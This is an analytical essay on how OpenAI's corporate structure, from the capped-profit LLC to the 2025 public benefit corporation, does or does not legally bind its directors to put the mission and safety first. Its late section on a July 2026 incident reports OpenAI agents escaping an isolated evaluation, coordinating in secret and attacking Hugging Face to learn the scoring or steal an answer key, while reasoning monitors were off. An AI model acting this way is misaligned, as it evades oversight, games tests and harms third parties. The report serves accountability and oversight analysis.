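From 2019 until October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm had a contractual duty to put its mission ahead of profit. A public benefit corporation (PBC) only has to balance the two, so OpenAI's clause was stronger as written. But it was unclear who could enforce it, because OpenAI's own nonprofit controlled the company that owed the duty, and the public was not a party to the contract.

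### A charity that chooses its own directors

OpenAI began as a charity. Its founders filed a certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015, and later attached a copy to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which registered the nonprofit with California's attorney general. The certificate created a corporation without stock, organized "exclusively for charitable and/or educational purposes". Its specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The founders wrote that this technology "will benefit the public" and that the nonprofit would "seek to open source" it "when applicable". These phrases are hard to enforce because the first is a prediction and the others express a qualified intention. The certificate does not mention AGI or safety.

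The terms about money are much firmer. The nonprofit's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and none of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If the nonprofit closes, whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to another charity or to a government for public use.

In a court filing of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that it has had one mission since its founding, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. The original certificate does not contain those words, but an amended certificate of April 2020, quoted in Not For Private Gain (2025), does. The new wording is more specific and arguably keeps the spirit of the old, but the amendment shows that the nonprofit could rewrite its purpose. Under the original bylaws, the directors are the nonprofit's only members. Members elect and remove directors and vote on changes to the certificate,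 so the people bound by the purpose choose their own successors without any outside vote.

Not For Private Gain relies on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. An act that seriously threatens those goals is beyond the corporation's powers, and the attorney general is responsible for protecting the beneficiaries. Charity law therefore placed a mandatory duty on OpenAI's directors, enforceable by the attorney general, years before OpenAI had investors. But almost any AI research could plausibly satisfy the 2015 purpose, which left an attorney general little to measure the directors' conduct against.

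In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. Posting these principles on a website gave no one a claim in court. They gained legal weight in 2019, when OpenAI began to refer to them in its contracts with investors.

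### The capped-profit company

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, more than it thought it could raise in donations. On March 11, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that the nonprofit managed as general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the returns but do not manage the business.

All investors and employees of OpenAI's for-profit partnership signed agreements that the partnership's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost their entire financial stake. OpenAI called advancing the Charter's aims the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the mission and the limited partners' interests might conflict, such as payouts to investors.

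When someone asked why OpenAI had not simply formed a public benefit corporation, co-founder Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI needed to "custom-write" its rules. According to Not For Private Gain, the rules he listed were a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.

The cap limited each first-round investor's return to 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The nonprofit would own any return above the cap. OpenAI negotiated caps individually and expected them to be lower in later rounds. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2021 that OpenAI had worried about an incentive for unlimited profit, where "more is always better".

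A cap of this kind is mandatory, but it governs who gets the money and doesn't oblige the company to build or release a model in any particular way. Until returns approach the cap, investors gain from every extra dollar, just as they would at a conventional company. An investor whose $10 million has become $200 million could still gain another $800 million. OpenAI also allowed itself to change the arrangement, writing in 2019 that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

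### The investor notice, sentence by sentence

OpenAI began its investor and employee paperwork with a notice in a large purple box. The for-profit arm later became a limited liability company, and the notice moved into its operating agreement. Almost the same text is on the cover of the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed an OpenAI affiliate in which employees held units.

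The notice begins by stating that the company "exists to advance" the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that safe AGI "is developed and benefits all of humanity". This statement of purpose could help a court interpret the rest of the agreement, but it doesn't require the company to do anything. It also makes the development of AGI part of the mission, which weakens Not For Private Gain's argument that OpenAI's mission is only for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it. However, the nonprofit's certificate supports that argument, and it ranks above a subsidiary's contract as a statement of the nonprofit's purpose.

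Under the next sentence, which is mandatory, the company's duty to the mission and the principles of the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Managers who knowingly sacrificed the mission to earn more for investors would violate this requirement. But the sentence does not define the duty, so managers who pursued revenue because they sincerely thought it would pay for safer AGI could claim to be fulfilling the duty.

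OpenAI then warned that the company "may never make a profit" and was under no obligation to do so. Here "may" means "might", so the first half of the sentence is a warning about risk. The second half removes a duty that investors might otherwise have claimed. Read literally, the notice ranks the mission above an obligation that the company did not have. The ranking still matters if an investor argues that another part of the agreement required the company to make money.

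The last substantive sentence is a permission, which left the company "free to reinvest" any or all of its cash flow in research, development and related expenses, without any obligation to its members. The Dodge brothers had successfully sued Ford for a dividend from its surplus, but members who had signed OpenAI's agreement would have had almost no basis for such a claim. However, the company was equally free to distribute the cash, or to spend it on a product launch that its safety staff opposed.

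The notice refers readers to section 6.4 of the agreement for details. Not For Private Gain noted in May 2025 that the operating agreement of OpenAI's main for-profit company was not public. Outsiders therefore knew that the mission took priority, but not how the agreement defined the managers' duty, limited their liability or allowed for amendments.

OpenAI also posted a blunter warning on its website, which Heise's *Investments are donations* reported. It told investors that they could lose all their money, and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" because it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. Legally, an investment in OpenAI was not a donation, since investors received an interest with a capped return that could reach a hundred times what they put in. The warning mainly protected OpenAI, because an investor who had read it could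 hardly claim that the company had misled her about its priorities.

### Why partnership and LLC law allowed this

A conventional Delaware corporation could not have adopted these terms, because its certificate cannot remove the directors' duty of loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. An LLC or partnership agreement can change or remove that duty, and must keep only the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. Courts use the covenant to fill gaps in an agreement and will not use it to contradict the agreement's terms, so an investor who had signed OpenAI's notice could not expect much help from it.

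This freedom allowed OpenAI to remove any duty to pursue profit, which was a permissive change, and to add a duty to put the mission first, which was a mandatory one. The permissive change needed no one to enforce it, because if an investor sued over lost profits, the managers could point to the notice. The duty to the mission had practical force only if someone was willing and able to hold the managers to it.

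### Who could enforce the priority?

The nonprofit was the obvious candidate to enforce the duty. It wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the for-profit arm, so it could give orders and replace managers without going to court. But this made the nonprofit responsible for policing its own subsidiary. Altman sat on the nonprofit's board for most of this period while running the business. He signed the Aestas agreement as chief executive of OpenAI GP, which acted as manager and, under a power of attorney, for the members.

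Investors were parties to the contract and could in principle have sued over a breach, but they had little reason to spend money enforcing a rule that put their returns second. Employees with units might have cared more about the mission, but under the Aestas agreement a departing member had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company, or the company would cancel all her units, including vested ones. An employee who left to challenge the company therefore risked losing what might have been most of her wealth, until OpenAI told former employees in May 2024 that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so.

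The public had no contractual rights. Delaware law allows an LLC agreement to grant rights to people who are not parties, so OpenAI could have named an outside enforcer, such as a university or another charity, but none of its published terms did so. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could act, but mainly through the nonprofit. *Not For Private Gain* argued that they could protect the mission because they supervised the nonprofit's directors, who fully controlled the business.

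OpenAI stated in its tax return for 2024 that each of the nonprofit's related organizations was "legally bound" to pursue its mission. No court has decided how far that duty went. In Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's turn toward profit, the jury found that he had sued too late, and neither judge nor jury ruled on the substance, according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*.

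### The promise to stop and assist

One promise in the OpenAI Charter is much more specific than the rest. Because OpenAI feared that the final stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions, it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Mission clauses rarely require specific conduct when a stated condition is met, and this one could require a company to stop competing in the work it was founded to do.

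The trigger depends on judging whether a rival shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously, is close to AGI and is ahead of OpenAI. In the Charter, OpenAI suggested that a typical condition might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Estimating that chance would require forecasting a competitor's unpublished research, and OpenAI did not name anyone else to make the estimate.

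Suppose a rival's chief executive announced a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI's managers could reply that the real chance was 40%, that the rival had a looser definition of AGI, that its safety work was inadequate, or that OpenAI was closer. Any of these answers would be enough to avoid the obligation, and OpenAI would have an obvious interest in finding one. The last is probably the easiest to give, because an executive who expects to have AGI soon is unlikely to conclude that someone else will get there first. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

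The required conduct is vague too. To "stop competing", OpenAI might have to end a training run, withdraw ChatGPT from sale or merely avoid a price war. Assistance could mean lending researchers, or handing over computers and model weights (the trained numbers that make a model work). In 2019 OpenAI mentioned the possibility of merging with a value-aligned organization, even if OpenAI's investors received smaller payouts or none.

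There were sensible reasons in 2018 to leave some of the conditions for helping another project open. Nobody knew which companies would lead, and a rigid rule might have forced OpenAI to help a project that only appeared to be safe. OpenAI could still have asked an independent panel to decide when the conditions were met, without fixing a numerical threshold in advance.

The promise had its greatest legal force under the partnership and LLC agreements, which gave the Charter's principles precedence over profit. At a minimum, this stopped investors from objecting if OpenAI chose to help a rival. It is much less certain that the agreements could have forced OpenAI to help. The notice's wording leaves unclear whether the company owed a duty to the Charter's principles or whether those principles merely outranked profit, and a court might not have treated a specific commitment as a "principle"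 at all. Altman described the provision as permissive. According to Not For Private Gain, he once said that an advantage of the structure was that it "allows" OpenAI to stop competing and start assisting.

The memorandum of understanding (MOU) that the nonprofit signed with the California Attorney General now requires the PBC to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain reads the restructuring agreements as also requiring the PBC to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. The promise remains on OpenAI's website, but the company has given little indication of how it now regards that promise. The duty to publish is easy to enforce, but the PBC can comply with it without keeping the promise.

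OpenAI issued new guiding principles in April 2026. The index.vn article *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* compared them with the Charter and found that OpenAI had moved from commitments about its own conduct toward suggestions for the whole technology industry. The new principles did not formally replace the Charter, but they make it harder to argue that OpenAI still regards every sentence of the Charter as a firm commitment.

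### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors, saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. The bylaws allowed the removal of a director with or without cause, so the board did not have to prove grounds for the removals. Microsoft had no vote, although *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that the company had invested $10 billion earlier that year.

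Within days of Altman's dismissal, almost all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. The board reinstated him less than a week after dismissing him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, said the dismissal had concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". The consumer group Public Citizen quoted her in a letter to California's attorney general and argued that her departure suggested the nonprofit was subordinate to the for-profit company.

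OpenAI's lawyers drew a different conclusion in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), writing that the nonprofit emerged "stronger than ever". In the months after Altman's dismissal, it added five independent directors, a stricter conflict of interest policy and a hotline for whistleblowers. The lawyers also rejected critics' claim that employees had supported Altman to protect their own financial stakes. Employees may have acted partly for that reason, since their units would have been worth much less if the company had collapsed, but many had also worked with Altman for years and had heard little from the board to justify his dismissal.

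The episode was a discouraging test of the board's power to dismiss a chief executive. The board had the legal authority to remove him but could not make his staff work for a successor. The directors' duty to the mission also did not clearly require them to uphold the dismissal. Microsoft, a conventional corporation with no such duty, would have gained most of OpenAI's expertise if the staff had moved there. Directors who cared only about the mission could reasonably have brought Altman back to prevent that.

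The board's dismissal of Altman was a poor test of the mission clause because the board did not accuse him of putting profit above the mission or of releasing a dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI and, by OpenAI's account, found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode does not show whether employees would have supported a board that publicly identified a serious breach of the Charter. It also does not show whether a court would have enforced the priority of the mission, since no one asked a court to do so.

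### The 2025 dispute over conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the LLC into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares and fund work in fields such as health care, education and science. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, the company cited the hundreds of billions of dollars that major companies were investing in AI and objected that the existing structure prevented the board from directly weighing investors' interests.

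That objection is some evidence that OpenAI took the priority of the mission seriously as a legal constraint. Not For Private Gain replied in April 2025 that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so advanced the mission. Ordinary Delaware law has the opposite priority, allowing directors to consider the public insofar as this benefits stockholders. OpenAI's board could not favor investors at the mission's expense, and Not For Private Gain suspected that OpenAI wanted the freedom to do so.

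On May 5 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Not For Private Gain welcomed the change but argued in a second letter that control would not keep the mission's priority enforceable. The operating agreement had given the LLC the same primary duty as the nonprofit, whereas a PBC's directors would by default only have to balance the mission against other interests. The nonprofit would also lose direct authority over the business. It could give instructions as the LLC's manager, whereas a controlling stockholder ordinarily acts by electing directors and voting on major transactions. The attorneys general have authority over the business through the nonprofit, so any reduction in the nonprofit's authority would also reduce theirs.

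The group listed six safeguards and compared how each would fare.

| Safeguard, as assessed by Not For Private Gain | LLC structure | Original PBC plan | Plan after May 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe the mission a duty that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| The nonprofit owns profits above a cap | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
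| Most directors are independent | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist promise | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The first column somewhat overstates how binding the old structure was. OpenAI had promised to stop and assist, but nobody had shown that anyone could enforce that promise. The table is more persuasive about what the conversion would remove, because a public statute sets out the default duties of a PBC's directors.

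OpenAI's letter of May 15 to California's attorney general responded to a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that was separate from Not For Private Gain but dealt with many of the same issues. OpenAI's lawyers promised that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a change of mission or a sale. Not For Private Gain had cited press reports that the power to remove directors was still undecided, and the letter resolved that uncertainty.

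The letter largely confirmed the critics' reading of the law on directors' duties. OpenAI's lawyers described the existing company as one where profit was "always subordinated to the social mission", and wrote that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against other interests. They presented the nonprofit's control as the assurance that the mission would survive, but offered no equivalent to the duty in the LLC agreement.

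OpenAI's best argument was that it needed to change its structure to raise money, and that if it fell behind, companies without a charitable mission might control AGI instead. Its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the unusual structure, and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on changes to it. Not For Private Gain answered that this argument assumed humanity would be better off if OpenAI won. It called that assumption doubtful given OpenAI's recent safety record, and more doubtful once OpenAI gave up the duty that set it apart from its rivals. It added that a charity worried about Chinese competition could offer its computing power and staff to another American developer.

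The investors' conditions also expose a weakness in the original design. The notice prevented existing investors from demanding profit, but it could not stop new investors from refusing to invest until OpenAI changed the terms. In the October 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general secured a duty to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but the mission lost the priority it had once had in all of the company's decisions.

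## What must OpenAI's directors do about safety under its present certificate?

On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider only the company's mission, and may not consider what a decision would earn or cost the stockholders. This duty is mandatory and stricter than the one Delaware law places on other PBC boards. But it governs the directors' reasons more than their actions, and no published term obliges them to hold back a dangerous model. A committee of the nonprofit has the power to hold one back but is not required to use it.

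### The October 2025 restructuring

Delaware approved the certificate of incorporation for OpenAI Group PBC on October 28, 2025, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a blog post by an incorporation agent. The PBC took over the business from the LLC, whose operating agreement had put the mission above profit in every decision. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, stopped managing the business directly and gave up its right to profits above the investors' caps.

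The Foundation received stock instead. OpenAI put the Foundation's initial stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion, compared with roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. The Foundation also holds a warrant that will entitle it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The nonprofit also lost its reserved power to govern AGI, which had once seemed central to its purpose. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that both arrangements have ended. The Foundation's influence over AGI now depends on its right to choose the PBC's directors and its authority over safety.

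The attorneys general of Delaware and California got that authority through negotiation. Kathy Jennings of Delaware began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments, which Not For Private Gain counts as twenty. California's version of the list is the memorandum of understanding (MOU).

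### The mission-only clause

Under the terms given in paragraph 8 of the MOU with the California Attorney General (2025), the PBC's board must "consider only the Mission" when it makes decisions on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". It "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same duty covers everything that members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role. Not For Private Gain locates the safety clause in Article III of the certificate, which also states the mission.

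The clause binds directors but not the engineers and managers who make most daily safety decisions, such as whether to pause a test. Directors do, however, have a general duty to set up some system for learning of serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. He alleged that the board had no committee and no regular process for monitoring food safety. OpenAI's directors might face a similar claim if they never asked whether the company could contain its models. The mission-only clause would make it hard for them to argue that safety was a minor part of their job.

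Under the clause, directors must consider the mission and ignore everything else. This is a duty to consider, like the one in Larkfield's mission-only draft, so informed and honest directors can fulfill it and still release the model.

OpenAI's mission can support either answer to many safety questions. Suppose the board must decide whether to restart a risky test of a model's hacking ability. Even if the directors consider only the mission, some might argue that people are safer if OpenAI knows what the model can do, while others might reply that OpenAI shouldn't run the test until it can contain the model.

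The ban on financial reasons is easier to apply, because emails and minutes can show that directors discussed revenue. But the Foundation complicates it, because it is both a stockholder, whose returns directors must ignore, and a charity that has promised billions of dollars for medical research and for protecting society from AI's risks. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake would lose $26 billion that it could otherwise have given away. A director who counted that loss would be considering a stockholder's finances and, arguably, the mission as well. The clause states no exception for the Foundation, which is a good reason to think directors aren't allowed to count the loss.

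Few people could sue over a breach. The Foundation would not need to, since it can replace the directors. A stockholder could bring a derivative suit, and might argue that the 2% ownership threshold in section 367 applies only to the statutory duty to balance, not to a separate term of the certificate. The stockholder's most likely remedy would again be an injunction. The attorneys general could also act, through their authority over the nonprofit and through the MOU.

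### What counts as "safety and security"?

No public document defines the phrase. The MOU includes the SSC's actions and decisions, so the committee can arguably bring a matter within the clause by taking it up. Otherwise the board must decide which issues qualify, and that decision determines whether it may consider financial interests.

Releasing a model that could help design a pathogen is plainly a safety issue. It is much less clear whether a military contract, a safety team's budget or a campaign against a safety bill is one. Not For Private Gain faulted the duty for not expressly covering lobbying. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years. A board could treat dissolving a team as a safety issue, or as an ordinary reorganization in which it may consider the savings.

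### Fitting the clause to the duty to balance

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires every PBC board to balance three interests. On safety issues, the mission-only clause bars OpenAI's directors from considering one of them, the stockholders' returns. It also excludes "any other interest", so if an OpenAI model hacks a company, the directors may consider that company's interests only as part of humanity's.

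The MOU describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a), under which the board manages a corporation unless the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. A certificate can assign some of the board's powers or duties to other people, who then exercise them to the extent it provides. OpenAI can therefore argue that its certificate removes safety issues from the board's usual responsibilities and puts them under the mission and the nonprofit's committee.

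OpenAI could also argue that section 365(a) applies to the management of the company as a whole. The statute sets no fixed weights, so on this reading directors could ignore returns when they judge a model's safety, consider them closely when they set prices or build data centers, and still balance the three interests it lists.

A stockholder who lost money because of a halted release could argue that a certificate cannot contradict a mandatory statute. Section 141(a) deals mainly with who exercises the board's powers, and it less clearly allows a certificate to limit what directors may consider. No court has considered the question. A judge would have good reasons to uphold the clause, since investors could read it before buying shares and two attorneys general insisted on it. If the clause failed, the directors could still put safety first under the ordinary duty to balance, but they could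 also consider profit again.

### The missing word "safely"

Reports in early 2026 that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission concerned the short mission description in the tax form that American charities file each year, not the certificate. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's descriptions year by year. The forms for 2016 and 2017 gave the goal as advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI later used the word "safely" in its description and then dropped it. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim discussed this change in an article carried by Claims Journal (2026).

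The edit did not change the nonprofit's legal mission, although the *OpenAI Report Card* treats it as a change. That mission is in the certificate of incorporation, and the directors would have to amend the certificate to change it. The MOU preserved the mission "as currently codified" there. The Delaware Department of Justice also describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

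Ebrahim's stronger argument does not depend on the tax form. He told Fortune that neither the Foundation's mission nor the PBC's explicitly mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for safety. The mission-only clause partly addresses this concern, because it names safety and security as subjects on which the PBC's directors have a special duty. But the test of their decisions is still the benefit of humanity, which leaves them room to accept considerable risk.

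### The nonprofit's stock and vetoes

The Foundation controls the PBC through its Class N common stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, but that right is not exclusive. Not For Private Gain reads Article V of the certificate as letting stockholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If votes had followed the initial shareholdings, removing a director whom the Foundation supported would have required the votes of about nine-tenths of the other stock. The Foundation would then have chosen the replacement.

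Under the MOU, the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to amend Article III, sell the company or its material assets, change its corporate governance guidelines or issue more Class N stock. It needs the same approval for most new kinds of stock that can vote for directors, and for amendments that would particularly harm the Class N holder.

These vetoes protect the mission-only clause from the PBC's managers and investors, but not from the Foundation. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the PBC's mission. This requirement does not expressly cover an amendment that deletes the mission-only clause but keeps the mission. California could still object that the deletion contradicted paragraph 8. Delaware obtained a broader promise of advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. The Foundation's board may also give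 up the Class N stock, and the Foundation's powers under the MOU last only as long as it holds that stock.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee oversees the safety of OpenAI's model development and deployment. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The California Attorney General also required the PBC and the nonprofit to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

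The wording of that contract determines whether a release can go ahead when the committee does nothing. It can if the committee must order a halt, but not if OpenAI needs the committee's approval before each release. Under the MOU, the right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, which could mean either arrangement. The contract is not public, and neither is the September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority.

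The committee's power to halt a release is permissive, but its members still have a duty when deciding whether to use it, because the MOU requires the nonprofit's directors to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission". Members who approved a model they expected to cause a catastrophe would breach that duty. If the model were merely risky, they would have about as much latitude as the PBC's directors.

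The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the PBC's board. He can attend all its meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors receive. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that he or the committee has dedicated staff. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees.

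The Foundation could probably fix this without OpenAI's agreement. The PBC must supply the people and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit, the board's chair, Bret Taylor, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which suggests one reason the Foundation might not have asked for this help.

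### One group of people on two boards

Taylor chairs both boards. By September 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom were also directors of the PBC. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". It does make disagreement between the boards less likely, but the nonprofit's oversight would be more valuable if its directors were not also the people it oversees.

On safety issues, the overlap creates little conflict in law, because a director must put the mission first on either board. The conflict arises earlier, when someone has to decide whether an issue concerns safety. The nine help to make that interpretation. As PBC directors, they may consider profit on every other subject, so a narrow reading benefits them as managers of a business that needs money.

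The MOU requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, and lets the PBC's board decide whether a director's outside interests could compromise her judgment. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. But David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are listed as customers on OpenAI's website. The *OpenAI Report Card* also cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, and says that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in Cerebras. The mission-only clause bars directors from considering such interests on safety issues, but it would be hard to prove that a director had done so.

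The MOU also requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI how these directors manage those duties in practice and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

### The delays Kolter described

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". At other times, the committee's requests for more information had delayed a model before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

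This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power, but it is limited. Kolter did not identify the models or the risks in the quoted passage, and the delays could predate the present certificate, since the committee was already operating in 2024. A company that readily accepts a short delay might still resist a long one. Two months later, OpenAI faced a much more serious problem with models it was testing internally.

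### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems.

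The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's summary of reports by OpenAI, outside investigators and the press.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents begin using an improvised message board inside OpenAI. A team notices agents communicating that month but does not grasp the significance. |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required". |
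| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the message board. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend, in more than 17,000 separate actions. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |

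In a letter of August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote that the intrusion was meant to steal an answer key so that the agents could cheat on the evaluation. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and concluded on August 26 that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's scoring worked.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Its responders could have stopped the evaluation on June 27. The company could have waited more than three days after the server crash to resume, or watched the agents more closely when it did. OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

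### Did the directors break the clause?

Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, assessed OpenAI's compliance with the twenty commitments in September 2026. It rated five as compliant, presumed compliance with eight more, and rated three as "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only duty, the resources for the nonprofit and the independence of the PBC's directors. It gave the mission-only duty that rating because, it said, the Hugging Face attack and other incidents "call into question" whether the PBC was adequately prioritizing safety.

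That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's conduct, but a weak argument that its directors broke the clause. The clause does not require safety precautions to be adequate. To show a breach, a plaintiff would need evidence that directors made a safety decision and weighed something other than the mission. No public evidence shows that the PBC's board or the SSC decided to continue the evaluation in June or resume it in July. If employees made those decisions alone, the clause did not directly apply. If directors approved the evaluations to find out how dangerous the models were, they may well have complied.

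What the directors would have to explain depends on what they knew. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the SSC about the message board, the June warning or the server crash. If the board received no reports of them, it would have to explain why its reporting system missed them. If it received reports and did nothing, it would have to explain its reasons, and the mission-only clause could then matter a great deal.

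The incident also exposed a possible gap in the SSC's authority. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but these agents caused damage during an internal evaluation, which OpenAI can run without releasing a model. The committee also oversees model development, and its approval right might cover a dangerous evaluation, but that depends on the unpublished contract.

OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly to Not For Private Gain's assessment. The company had said earlier that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's report, that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by early September and that OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of its safety practices.

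OpenAI has since described some of its decisions in terms that fit the clause. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Directors who ignored stockholders' interests would accept such a disadvantage. But OpenAI did not explain what part the PBC's board or the SSC played in the decision, and managers could have made the same choice to avoid another embarrassing attack.

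### The second director and the annual report

The MOU gave OpenAI a year to have a director other than Kolter who served only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the SSC. According to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), he worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop a standard method of training models from human feedback, and later advised the US government on AI. He attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

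Whether Christiano's appointment met California's condition depends on the word "current". The MOU required "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was not a director when the parties signed it. OpenAI had also written that an existing Foundation director would "transition" to that role. Delaware asked only for two directors who did not sit on the PBC's board, and the Foundation now has them. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, but calls this the bare minimum.

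A strict reading would have made little difference to the overlap between the two boards. If an existing director had left the PBC's board and Christiano had not joined, two of the Foundation's ten directors would have been separate from the PBC, compared with two of eleven now. Christiano's expertise is probably worth more to the SSC than that small difference. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify.

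OpenAI has given them little to verify about the SSC. The MOU requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. Delaware's statute requires a statement only every two years, and only to stockholders. Counting from the restructuring, the first report was due in late October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in September, and none is known to have appeared in the weeks since. OpenAI could argue that the MOU sets a frequency and not a date, but that argument weakens every month.

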